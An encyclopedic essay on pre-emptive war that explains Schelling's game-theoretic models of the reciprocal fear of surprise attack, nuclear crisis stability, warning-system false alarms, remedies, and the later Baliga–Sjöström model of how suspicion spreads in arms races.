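# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the rarity of pre-emptive war

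## What pre-emptive war is

A war is pre-emptive when the side that starts it expects to be attacked within days or weeks and wants the advantage of striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example of how two parties could reach that point without either wanting a fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on without end.

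Schelling had in mind the United States and the Soviet Union. He first set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think-tank. He asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small temptation to attack until it was large enough to cause a war. His models only partly support that intuition, but the idea that mutual fear can start a war became a standard part of strategic thought. Yet such wars are hard to find. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967 as arguably the only unambiguous case in a century, and cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. How puzzling this is depends partly on which wars count as pre-emptive.

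### Pre-emptive and preventive war

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war by what the attacker believes and wants. A pre-emptor expects an attack very soon and strikes to get the benefit of moving first. It does not want the war but sees no way to avoid it. A preventer does not expect an imminent attack. It wants war now to stop a rival from growing stronger, because it worries about what the rival will do or demand with that strength and expects a later war to go worse. RAND similarly describes a pre-emptor as wanting to strike first rather than second, and a preventer as wanting to fight sooner rather than later.

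Israel's attack in 1967 was pre-emptive, because it was meant to forestall an assault that Israel expected from its neighbours. Its bombing of the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, because the facility posed no immediate threat but might in time have given Iraq a nuclear bomb.

A government considering pre-emption must judge quickly, from ambiguous preparations, whether its rival intends to attack, while one considering prevention must forecast how strong the rival will be in some years' time. The further off a government expects an attack to be, the weaker its motive to pre-empt, because it can usually wait and pre-empt later if matters get worse.

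Because the definition depends on what the attacker believes, a war can be pre-emptive even if the attacker was mistaken about the threat. A householder who shoots a burglar, not realizing he was about to leave, has still pre-empted, and so has a government that attacks because it mistakes a rival's military exercise for the start of an invasion. A definition that required a real impending attack would exclude the wars Schelling worried about, in which neither side meant to attack until it suspected the other would.

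A war is not pre-emptive if the government that starts it only pretends to expect an imminent attack, and it should be classified by its real motive. Governments have a reason to pretend, since international law tends to accept a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and to reject a preventive one, which makes open prevention politically damaging. Official labels are therefore weak evidence. Washington and London called the 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emption, but RAND classes it as preventive because Iraq did not seem poised to launch an attack that the allies could not have pre-empted later. The order of the opening moves can also mislead. Levy points out that states seeking a preventive war sometimes try to provoke the other side into starting it, to shift the blame. He argues that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise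 first.

Not everyone draws the line here. The US Department of Defense has reserved "preemptive attack" for cases with "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". RAND rightly finds this too narrow for analysis, since it excludes attackers who act on fear and guesswork without such evidence. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, would replace imminence with certainty, so that a war is pre-emptive if the attacker is forestalling a certain and unjustified violation of rights. That may suit a theory of just war, but it works less well for explaining why wars start, because a state that is certain of an attack ten years away has no need to strike now. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, treats much of the distinction as moral preference rather than analysis. That criticism has some merit when politicians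 use the words to praise or condemn. But whether a government would have attacked when it did without fearing an imminent attack is a question of fact, even if the archives do not always settle it.

Mixed cases are a more serious difficulty. Israel faced a long-term danger at Osirak but believed it would soon lose the chance to remove it, which put it under the kind of time pressure more typical of pre-emption. In 1914 Germany had a preventive motive, because it feared that by 1917 it could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. Once the July crisis began, Germany, Russia and France each also wanted to strike before its enemies could. For such reasons Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, and keeps "preventive war" for wars in which that motive was the primary cause. The same caution suits pre-emptive war, since anyone who counts such wars has to decide how large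 a part the pre-emptive motive must have played.

### The security dilemma and crisis stability

States that want only to be safe can still alarm each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes the dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. A citizen can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone except criminals. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The security dilemma can damage relations for decades and drive arms races without bringing any state close to a first strike.

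Crisis stability concerns the shorter period in which war already looks possible. A crisis is stable if neither side has a strong incentive to strike first. In the 1950s American nuclear deterrence rested on bombers alone, and the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter warned that in a confrontation Moscow might be tempted to destroy those based near the Soviet Union before they could take off. The solution was a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. Both superpowers eventually built one, with missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. Such a force leaves an attacker little to gain from striking first, because the attacker cannot escape retaliation, and it lets the defender wait to see whether an alarm is real.

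Counterforce weapons, which target the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities, increase the incentive to strike first. A side that expects to lose its arsenal to such an attack has a reason to fire while it still can, and if the counterforce weapons are themselves vulnerable, both sides have that reason. Advocates of these weapons hoped they would limit the damage of a nuclear war and make American threats more believable.

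### First-strike advantage and offence dominance

First-strike advantage is how much better a side does by striking first than by letting its rival strike first. The Israeli air strike that opened the 1967 war is a clear example. It devastated the Arab air forces by surprise, and Israel could hardly have achieved the same result by waiting for those aircraft to attack.

Offence dominance is a condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, whoever moves first. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, gives an example from before organised military supply, when a king had to pay his army from the treasury at home but could let it live by plunder abroad. Shortly before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV argued that it would be more convenient to put his troops on Spanish lands than to feed them at his own subjects' expense. The same reasoning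 would have applied if Spain had marched first.

Scholars often treat the two ideas as one. Fearon's own measure of the offence-defence balance is the gap between what a state can expect from attacking and from defending. A bigger first-strike advantage widens that gap, and so does easier plunder. Jervis also puts both ideas under one heading, but he asks two separate questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack first or absorb an attack, which affects pre-emption.

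The advantage of striking first can vary between weapons in the same crisis. Jervis writes that in 1914 the continental powers believed the army that moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Nobody believed this of fleets, because of submarines, mines and coastal fortifications, and each navy prepared to defend. The advantage can also depend on how a state deploys a weapon. Fearon notes that nuclear weapons favour defence when they are deployed to survive a first strike and retaliate, but would favour attack if they were kept on bombers at exposed airfields.

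### Reading a payoff table

Game theorists set out a choice of this kind as a table. Each side picks an action without knowing what the other will pick, and each cell gives the value of the result, first to side A and then to side B. Schelling used these numbers for surprise attack:

| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **A holds back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

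In the table, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B attacks, A gets 0 by attacking as well and −0.5 by holding back, so A should attack. If B holds back, A gets 0.5 by attacking and 1 by holding back, so A should hold back. The same is true of B, since the table is symmetrical.

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side is making its best response to the other, so neither has an incentive to change. This table has two equilibria. One is peace, the result both sides like best. The other is mutual attack, because if each side expects the other to attack, neither can do better by holding back alone.

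The game is known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is a poorer meal but a sure one, and then the rest get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so the only reason to leave is doubt that the others will stay. As Jervis observes, a hunter who voices that doubt gives the others more reason to expect him to leave.

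Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will attack. Using the table's values, attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) to A, and holding back is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so with these numbers A attacks only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack.

Now change one number. Suppose that a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5 to the attacker instead of 0.5, so that winning a war is better than peace:

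| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| **A holds back** | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to attack if B attacks, but now A also does better to attack if B holds back, getting 1.5 instead of 1. The only equilibrium is mutual attack, which leaves both sides with 0 when they could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named for two prisoners under separate interrogation, each of whom can go free by accusing the other of a serious crime, unless the other accuses him too. Reassurance does not help, because even a side that is certain of its rival's good faith gains by attacking. To avoid mutual attack in a single round, the players need an enforceable agreement. Jervis adds that cooperation becomes possible if they expect to meet repeatedly, though that is less comforting when the first round may destroy one of them.

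The burglar and the householder are in a stag hunt, as are any two rivals who both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. Their only motive for attacking is fear of being attacked, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a side also has an offensive motive and may attack even if it does not expect its rival to. An observer who sees only that both sides fought cannot tell which game they were playing, which is another reason to define pre-emption by motive.

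In the stag hunt, much depends on how badly a side fares if it holds back and its rival attacks. If the −0.5 in the first table were −5, A should attack once it sees a chance of more than one in eleven that B will. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. The hunter is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. But Jervis thinks most states are not in this position. He writes that people are easy to kill, while states can usually survive a good deal of damage. A state that can survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of one. The householder is easy to kill, so he has more reason than most governments to shoot on a slight suspicion.

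## Schelling's models of mutual fear

In the stag hunt, a side's choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. That chance may depend partly on what the rival wants and partly on what it fears, including the first side's own fear. Schelling was looking for a "multiplier" effect that would make such fears compound. He accepted that people who think a situation is explosive may respond by attacking, but he wanted to know whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

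Schelling's two main models differ on whether mutual fear compounds the danger of war. In one, each side knows exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason, and fear adds nothing to the danger until that risk passes a threshold, beyond which fear makes war certain. In the other, each side depends on a fallible warning system, and fear does compound the danger, because sensible precautions by one side can raise the danger to both.

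### Bombers on alert

The immediate worry was the vulnerability of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, discussions in early 1958 led President Eisenhower to ask the Defense Department for a report on how to reduce it. The command was already trying to react faster. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of Schelling's paper, reports that by October 1957 the force's commander was placing up to a third of the bombers on fifteen-minute alert. After a warning, they would take off and fly to a set point, and continue to their targets only if they received a further order.

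Bombers that take off on ambiguous evidence will sometimes be responding to a false alarm. In April 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether Moscow might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch its own weapons. That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off because meteorites and birds had appeared on radar screens. He imagined Soviet bombers taking off in response to a similar error and the two fleets meeting over the Arctic, with each side concluding that war had begun.

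In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed the "open-skies" plan, under which each superpower would observe the other's military forces to guard against surprise attack. Schelling wrote his paper in London between February and April 1958. In July Moscow agreed to a conference on surprise attack, and experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries began meeting in Geneva in November. In a Moscow broadcast that the CIA transcribed, the chief Soviet delegate called for practical measures that states could take at once. By December Schelling had moved to RAND for a year and had written a second paper, which dealt mainly with remedies.

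### Known risks do not multiply

Schelling began by listing the fears one at a time. Let P₁ be the chance that side B simply prefers to attack, P₂ the chance that B thinks A prefers to, P₃ the chance that B thinks A thinks B prefers to, and so on. The overall chance that B attacks is then

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

Ten terms of 10 per cent each would bring the total to about 65 per cent, which is the simplest form of the intuition that fear compounds. But Schelling gave up this approach because the formula does not generate the terms. A player has to guess each one separately, and can make only as many guesses as time and stamina allow.

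He needed a model that started from a few numbers and let each side's expectations follow from the other's. So he went back to the stag hunt and wrote *h* for the value of a successful surprise attack:

| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | *h*, −*h* |
| **A holds back** | −*h*, *h* | 1, 1 |

As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. Each side also has some chance, P, of attacking when it should not. Schelling leaves open whether this happens because the side is irrational, because it secretly prefers war, or because someone sends off the bombers by mistake. Both sides know both values of P, and each knows that the other knows them. Otherwise each would have to guess the other's P, then guess at the other's guess, and the endless series would return. Finally, Schelling assumes that both sides will choose mutual restraint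 if both can see that it is the best possible outcome for both.

Suppose B intends to hold back. If A attacks, it gets *h* when B does hold back and 0 when B attacks after all, which is worth (1 − P)*h* on average. If A holds back, it gets 1 when B does the same and −*h* when B attacks, which is worth (1 − P) − P*h*. So A does better to hold back if

(1 − P) − P*h* > (1 − P)*h*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *h* − P*h*. The term −P*h* is then on both sides and cancels, leaving

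P < 1 − *h*

A may also attack by mistake, but that only mixes the two results and does not change which is better. The condition must hold for each side's P. Peace holds at any known risk below 50 per cent when *h* is 0.5, but only below 5 per cent when *h* is 0.95 and a successful surprise is almost as good as peace.

With *h* at 0.5 and P at 0.2 for each side, the table becomes:

| | B intends to attack | B intends to hold back |
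|---|---|---|
| **A intends to attack** | 0, 0 | 0.4, −0.4 |
| **A intends to hold back** | −0.4, 0.4 | 0.64, 0.64 |

If both intend to hold back, the probability that both do is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A is as likely to surprise B as B is to surprise A, so the gains and losses from those cases cancel. Peace is worth less than before, but it is still the best outcome for both, and both still choose it. The 36 per cent chance that at least one side attacks comes entirely from the risks Schelling put in at the start, not from fear.

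Now raise P to 0.8 for each side:

| | B intends to attack | B intends to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **A intends to attack** | 0, 0 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| **A intends to hold back** | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.04, 0.04 |

A and B now each do better by attacking, whatever the other intends. The game has changed from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

One dangerous side is enough to make both attack. If P is 0.8 for B but only 0.2 for A, then A gets 0.1 by attacking and −0.14 by holding back, so it attacks. B would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 0.46 to it, compared with 0.4 for attacking a side that intends to hold back. But B knows that A will attack, so B attacks too. The result would be the same even if A's own P were zero.

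Retellings often miss this result. As Wilson notes, Jervis credits Schelling with capturing the danger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma does appear in the paper, but only when the known risks are already high. Below the limit, the fear that the other side will attack out of fear changes nobody's decision. Above it, that fear turns a risk of, say, 60 per cent into a certainty. Fear can make a great difference at the limit, but it never raises the risk in steps, such as from 10 per cent to 20 and then 40.

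Schelling also tried a version in which the two sides move in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think" suspicion. If B moves last, it has no later attack to fear, so it chooses to hold back and attacks only with its built-in probability. A, moving just before, knows this and can work out its own best choice, and each earlier choice can be worked out the same way. The built-in risks add up over many turns, so a risk of 5 per cent a turn comes to about 51 per cent over fourteen turns. If the accumulated risk from either side is too high, whoever moves first attacks at once. Otherwise, neither side ever chooses to attack. Spreading the same total risk over more turns does not change the result.

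The same applies to the burglar and the householder when each knows how likely the other is to shoot from sheer preference. If that chance is too low to make either of them shoot, and both can see this, neither has any reason to fear a shot fired in self-defence.

The argument here depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that both players will settle on peace. The table for P = 0.2 still has two equilibria, one of which is mutual attack, so a player who doubted that the other would choose peace could still have reason to attack. Schelling concedes that his rule for choosing between the equilibria is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise. The second assumption is that both sides know both risks, and models with private doubts can give quite different results. In a real crisis, the size of the rival's P is likely to be in dispute.

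### Nervousness

Compounding does occur if people shoot out of nervousness. Suppose the householder and the burglar are each more likely to shoot when frightened, and each more frightened when he thinks the other is likely to shoot. The householder's nervousness then frightens the burglar, whose fright makes the householder more nervous, and both become more likely to shoot. Schelling observes that two simultaneous equations would describe this and produce the compounding he had been looking for.

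In some of Schelling's models, a small increase in fear makes a player slightly more likely to attack, because the players do not make decisions. In the game with known risks, each player compares two options and picks the better one, so a small increase in fear either changes the choice or has no effect. A nervous man becomes slightly more likely to shoot, but it is harder to see why a rational player would respond to bad news by becoming slightly more likely to attack.

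Schelling's partial answer was that a government might behave this way even if none of its members did. Imagine a council that votes on whether to attack. Its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, and chance decides who is absent on the day of the vote. As the rival looks more threatening, more members favour attack and a majority becomes more likely. The rival's council responds in the same way. Schelling found a better answer in the machinery that was then worrying Dulles and Gromyko.

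### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can fail in two ways. Its operators may mistake an approaching bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given system, reducing one increases the other. A commander who demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms.

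Let R be a warning system's reliability, the chance that it detects a real attack in time to prevent surprise. Let F be the chance that its owner attacks because of a false alarm. Making the system more sensitive raises both R and F. P, the total chance that a side attacks when it should not, now includes F as well as any earlier risk.

Better warning does have a calming effect. A surprise succeeds only if the victim's system fails, so attacking a side that holds back is worth (1 − R)*h* instead of *h*. For two similar sides, the condition for peace becomes

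P < 1 − (1 − R)*h*

With *h* at 0.5 and no warning, the limit on P is one half, as before. If both warning systems detect 80 per cent of attacks, the limit rises to 0.9. But more sensitive systems also produce more false alarms, which raises P.

Schelling supposes that each side observes how sensitive the other's warning system is and sets its own to get the best expected result. Greater sensitivity helps A if B attacks but hurts A if B would not have attacked. If B makes its system more sensitive, B becomes more likely to attack by mistake, so A gains more from being able to detect an attack. A's own false alarms also do it less harm, because a mistaken attack is less likely to destroy a peace that would otherwise have lasted. Both changes lead A to raise its sensitivity, which makes A more dangerous to B, and B adjusts in turn. Although neither side decides to attack, each accepts a higher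 chance of attacking by mistake, so rational planning can reproduce the behaviour of the two nervous men.

Schelling gave the equations without a worked case, but Wilson supplies one. It sets *h* at 0.4 and assumes that F is 0.4 for a system that detects nothing and rises steadily to 0.7 for one that detects everything. These risks are absurdly high for any real warning system, but they make the process easy to follow. If both sides start with systems that detect nothing and then repeatedly adjust to each other, the values work out as follows:

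| | Attacks detected | Risk of attacking on a false alarm, each side | Chance that neither side attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40% | 36% |
| After 1 adjustment | 38% | 51% | 24% |
| After 2 | 61% | 58% | 17% |
| After 3 | 74% | 62% | 14% |
| After 4 | 82% | 65% | 12% |
| Resting point | 92% | 68% | 10% |

Every adjustment is the best reply to what the other side is doing at the time. Yet the chance of peace falls to less than a third of its original level, even though both sides end up with excellent detection.

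The bad result does not depend on short-sighted players. In the gradual process, the players can seem not very rational, because each assumes that its rival's settings will stay put and is wrong every time. Schelling answered this concern with a version in which each side knows what the other's equipment can do but cannot see how it has been set. Each chooses its setting once. The resting point of the gradual process is also an equilibrium of this game, since neither side can do better there by changing its setting alone.

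### When the adjustment settles and when it explodes

Suppose that some shock, such as a change of commander, raises A's false-alarm risk by one percentage point, and that each side responds to any rise in the other's risk by raising its own half as much. B adds half a point, A adds a quarter in reply, B adds an eighth, and so on. A's risk ends up about 1.33 points higher. This is the multiplier that the game with known risks could not produce. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two responses, it equals

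1 / (1 − *ab*)

With both responses at 0.9, the original point of risk grows to more than five points. If the product of the two responses reaches 1, the risks keep climbing, and Schelling calls the system explosive. He calls it stable if the product is below 1. At the resting point in Wilson's example, each response is about 0.55, which gives a multiplier of about 1.4.

As the risk of an attack by B nears the limit beyond which A would rather attack than wait, the best sensitivity for A's radar rises steeply. Past that limit, a side that thought ahead would stop adjusting its radar and attack on purpose. Gradual adjustment can therefore bring the two sides to the point at which war is certain if both know the risks.

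Whether one side's alertness makes the other more alert depends on the equipment. If B can greatly improve its detection while adding few false alarms, A has little more to fear from B but is less likely to catch B by surprise. A mistaken attack would then be worse for A than before, so A may do best to make its own warning system less sensitive.

Schelling took the term "multiplier" from his earlier work in economics. Wilson shows that he had spent the 1940s building Keynesian models, in which extra investment raises national income by more than the sum invested and the economy is stable if the multiplier is finite. Schelling applied the same test to nuclear deterrence. Wilson argues that strategists then used the word "stability" for policies they already favoured, with little attention to the model behind it. His criticism of how the word was used is fair, but it does not undermine the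 mechanism, which requires only that governments become readier to fire when their rivals do. However, Schelling did not estimate how strong those responses were in 1958, so we cannot tell from his model whether the superpowers were in the stable case or the explosive one.

### Remedies

Both sides would gain if both made their warning systems less sensitive. In Schelling's model, if two equally trustworthy sides agree to have identical systems, the best agreement is to have no warning at all. In Wilson's example, this would restore the initial 36 per cent chance of peace. Schelling compares the two sides to armed watchmen who patrol the same building and are each inclined to shoot on sight. Both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot. The argument fails if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, because then some warning is needed to make attack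 unattractive.

Enforcement is difficult because an inspector can count radar stations but cannot see the decision rules on which the danger largely depends: how long a commander will wait to be sure, and what risks he will accept in an emergency. A government could promise to wait and then order its officers to fire at the first signal, and nothing visible would change. The other side could not seek redress afterwards, because the breach would have an effect only if it led to war.

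So Schelling looked for changes that a rival could see. One was for a side to reduce its own capacity for surprise. Suppose that, in the game with known risks, *h* is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. A gets 0.2 by attacking and 0.12 by holding back, so it attacks. B does the same, and both get nothing. If A plainly cannot surprise B, attacking is worth 0 to A and holding back is worth 0.08, so A holds back. B can see this and holds back too. A is better off without its military advantage, even though B is the more dangerous of the two.

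Blunting can also help when a successful surprise is worth more than peace. If a successful surprise is worth 1.5 but each side has only an even chance of achieving it, attacking a side that holds back is worth 0.75 on average. Peace is again the best outcome for both, as long as neither side's known risk exceeds 25 per cent.

Another remedy was to pay for the rival's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a rich country might do well to help a poorer rival detect attacks more accurately, making the rival harder to surprise and less prone to false alarms. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) suggests that the superpowers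 might even exchange land so that each could build observation posts on the other's soil. However, some improvements to warning systems would lead each side to choose a setting that produces more false alarms than before.

The second-strike force, the remedy that came to dominate nuclear strategy, was hardly present in the original paper. According to Wilson, Schelling took the idea from Wohlstetter and others at RAND later in 1958. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) connected it with false alarms: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A force that must take off within fifteen minutes may deter a rival, but every alarm forces a choice between starting a war by mistake and losing the force on the ground. A second-strike force spares a government that choice. Its rival knows this, so it has less reason to expect a hasty attack and can also wait.

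This reasoning sometimes favours more weapons over fewer. Schelling imagines a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival. Each missile the rival fires has an even chance of destroying one of the country's own. If the country has 200 missiles, the rival must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the rival must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. At higher numbers, therefore, a country gains less by cheating on a treaty or pulling slightly ahead in an arms race. Schelling admits that the calculation is too simple to make much of a case for arms races, but he uses it to argue that disarmament does not automatically make a first strike less tempting and that each proposal needs separate study.

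Schelling acknowledged a drawback. If neither superpower could hope to disarm the other, an American threat to answer a Soviet attack on a third country with all-out nuclear war would look like a threat of suicide. He thought threats of limited retaliation might take its place, since the victim of a limited strike would have less reason to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. But he conceded that a war of limited reprisals might be at least as hard to contain as a local war.

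None of this shows how a government will decide, which may be what its rival most needs to know in a crisis. Schelling proposed that governments plan ways to prove they are not attacking. Ordinary arms inspectors look for signs of cheating and are gradually reassured when they find none. A government wrongly suspected of launching an attack needs to supply positive evidence within hours, for example by flying its bombers where the other side's radar can see them. Unlike a government that is cheating, it wants the inspectors to succeed. He therefore recommended giving any inspection system, even one set up to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, more staff and better communications than its normal work required.

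A government can also show restraint without a treaty. In the *Reciprocal Measures* essay, Schelling proposes that each superpower build forces that are good at surviving an attack and poor at starting one, and continue only if the other does likewise. He points to the unwritten rules that already seemed to keep patrolling bombers behind certain lines. But the rival has to understand the gesture, and a large programme to protect missiles and improve communications could look like preparation for war.

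Two sides may find it hard to step back even if both want to. If both are on extraordinary alert, each can deter an attack while it stays on alert, but whichever relaxes first becomes vulnerable to the other. Neither can safely stay on alert for long, because crews tire, aircraft have to land, and false alarms become more likely. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argues that the two would have to stand down together, on a schedule they had thought about beforehand, and that each might have to admit observers it would never accept in normal times.

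## The case that mutual fear can start a war

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that pre-emption would be the last step on almost any path to all-out nuclear war. A government that expects retaliation has little to gain from an unprovoked nuclear attack. It might still attack if it thought its rival was about to, because waiting could then be even worse. A border clash or an accident might start the crisis, but it would probably become all-out war only if some government concluded that an attack was coming and that it was better to strike first. On this view, the rarity of past pre-emptive wars is only mildly reassuring, because nuclear powers have never fought an all-out nuclear war.

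How much a government would lose by waiting depends on its forces. In the late 1950s Wohlstetter, with the exposed American bombers in mind, argued that only weapons that could survive an attack would deter one. He was replying to the many people who assumed that deterrence would follow automatically once both superpowers had nuclear weapons.

In Schelling's game, mutual fear did not compound when the risks were known. Real governments rarely know the risks they face, and when later theorists made each side's motives private, mutual fear did compound, even without faulty radar.

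### How suspicion spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, imagine two governments that must decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. The values to side A are:

| | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
| **A does not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the cost of the weapon to A, *g* is the gain from having it when B does not, and *d* is the loss from lacking it when B has it. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. The cost includes more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons, or wants to please a group that favours them, has a low *c*, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

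A government whose cost is below *g* will arm whatever its rival does. All the others would rather that nobody armed, but they may arm out of fear. If *p* is the chance that the rival arms, arming is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *c* on average and not arming is worth −*pd*. So a government arms if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*g* + *pd*

Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that *g* is 0.05. Then 5 per cent of possible governments are hostile in the sense that they would arm in any case. Every government knows this about its rival, so it must put *p* at 5 per cent or more. If *d* is 1.2, the right-hand side is now 0.1075, and governments with costs up to that level will arm too. That makes *p* nearly 11 per cent, which is enough to worry governments with slightly higher costs, and so on. The share that arms grows as follows:

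| Round of reasoning | If the loss *d* is 1.2 | If the loss *d* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 16% |
| 7 | 69% | 18% |
| 9 | 100% | 19% |
| Final share | 100% | 20% |

These rounds are steps of reasoning that each government can work through before it acts. If the loss is 1.2, even the most peaceful possible government will arm. Two such governments would end up in an arms race although neither wanted one and each thought it very unlikely that the other did. Even if *g* were 0.001, so that only one possible government in a thousand was hostile, the chain would still reach every government, though it would take more rounds.

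The two columns differ for the same reason that Schelling's warning systems could be explosive or stable. When *d* is 1.2, each extra point of risk adds 1.15 points to the share that arms, so each increase leads to a larger one. Each point adds only 0.75 when *d* is 0.8, and the original 5 per cent stops growing once it has quadrupled.

Baliga and Sjöström's general rule, the "multiplier condition", is that arming spreads to every government if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* at every level of cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of possible governments with costs no higher than *c*. With the evenly spread costs of the example, the condition holds whenever *d* is 1 or more. Baliga and Sjöström assume that *d* is larger than the highest possible cost, so that any government would arm if it were sure that its rival would. The 0.8 example does not meet that assumption, since governments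 with costs above 0.8 would never arm, but the same inequality shows where the spread stops. Even under their assumption, the spread can stop if low-cost governments are scarce, because a cautious government is then unlikely to be facing one.

Jervis had suggested that such spirals happen partly because governments do not understand them. In this model, they happen even though governments understand everything except each other's costs. The result depends on those costs varying by degrees. Andrew Kydd's earlier model had only greedy and security-seeking states, and if the greedy ones were rare, the others had no reason to arm. When costs vary continuously, some government is always just nervous enough to join those already arming.

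The result holds only if the two sides are quite uncertain about each other. If each side knows roughly what the other's costs are, so that nearly all the possible values lie close together, the multiplier condition fails and restraint is possible again. Restraint is also possible if just one side's motives are clear to the other. The argument therefore applies better to rivals who know little about each other's leaders than to governments with a long record of dealing with each other.

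### Whether talking helps

Every government in this model wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so one might expect all of them to offer the same reassurances, which would then be worthless. Honesty would not work either, because the governments most inclined to arm would do better to pose as peaceful than to admit their inclination and prompt their rivals to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find a way for talk to keep both sides from arming. Before deciding, each government sends either a conciliatory message or an aggressive one. The most peaceful governments send the conciliatory message, and so do the most hostile, who want to catch their rivals unarmed. The aggressive message comes from governments in between, which are fairly inclined to arm but will hold back if they are sure the other side will too. If both messages are aggressive, each side learns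 that the other is in this middle group, and neither arms. If the messages differ, both arm. If both are conciliatory, the peaceful governments stay unarmed and occasionally face a hostile rival that has armed.

The middling governments speak aggressively because they care most about knowing what the rival will do, and they accept more arms races in exchange. This also helps peaceful governments, which can now rule out a middling rival when they hear a conciliatory message. Suspicion then no longer spreads from one type of government to the next. If hostile governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

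This is only one possible outcome. The two sides might ignore each other's messages, or settle on another pattern of talk that preserves peace only about half the time. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the different strategies with two historical examples, which do not test the model. Hitler accepted a limit on the German fleet in 1935 without intending to respect it, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it.

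### From arming to attacking

The model is about weapons, but Baliga and Sjöström suggest that it could also describe two nations deciding whether to attack. In that case, *c* is the cost of starting a war, *g* the gain from surprising a rival that holds back, and *d* the loss from suffering a surprise attack. War is much more expensive than weapons, which raises *c*, and a surprise attack is much worse than falling behind in an arms race, which raises *d*. The spread of fear depends on how large *d* is compared with *c*, so the move from arming to attacking could make the problem better or worse. A second-strike force helps because it reduces *d*, the loss a state risks by waiting, without reducing *c*.

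Some of the results apply less easily to war. If striking first brings a very large advantage, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless. Talk also can't fix imperfect warning systems, since two governments may sincerely promise peace and still misread their radar. The model also assumes that acting places the same burden on a government whether or not its rival acts too, which is more plausible for building a missile than for fighting a war.

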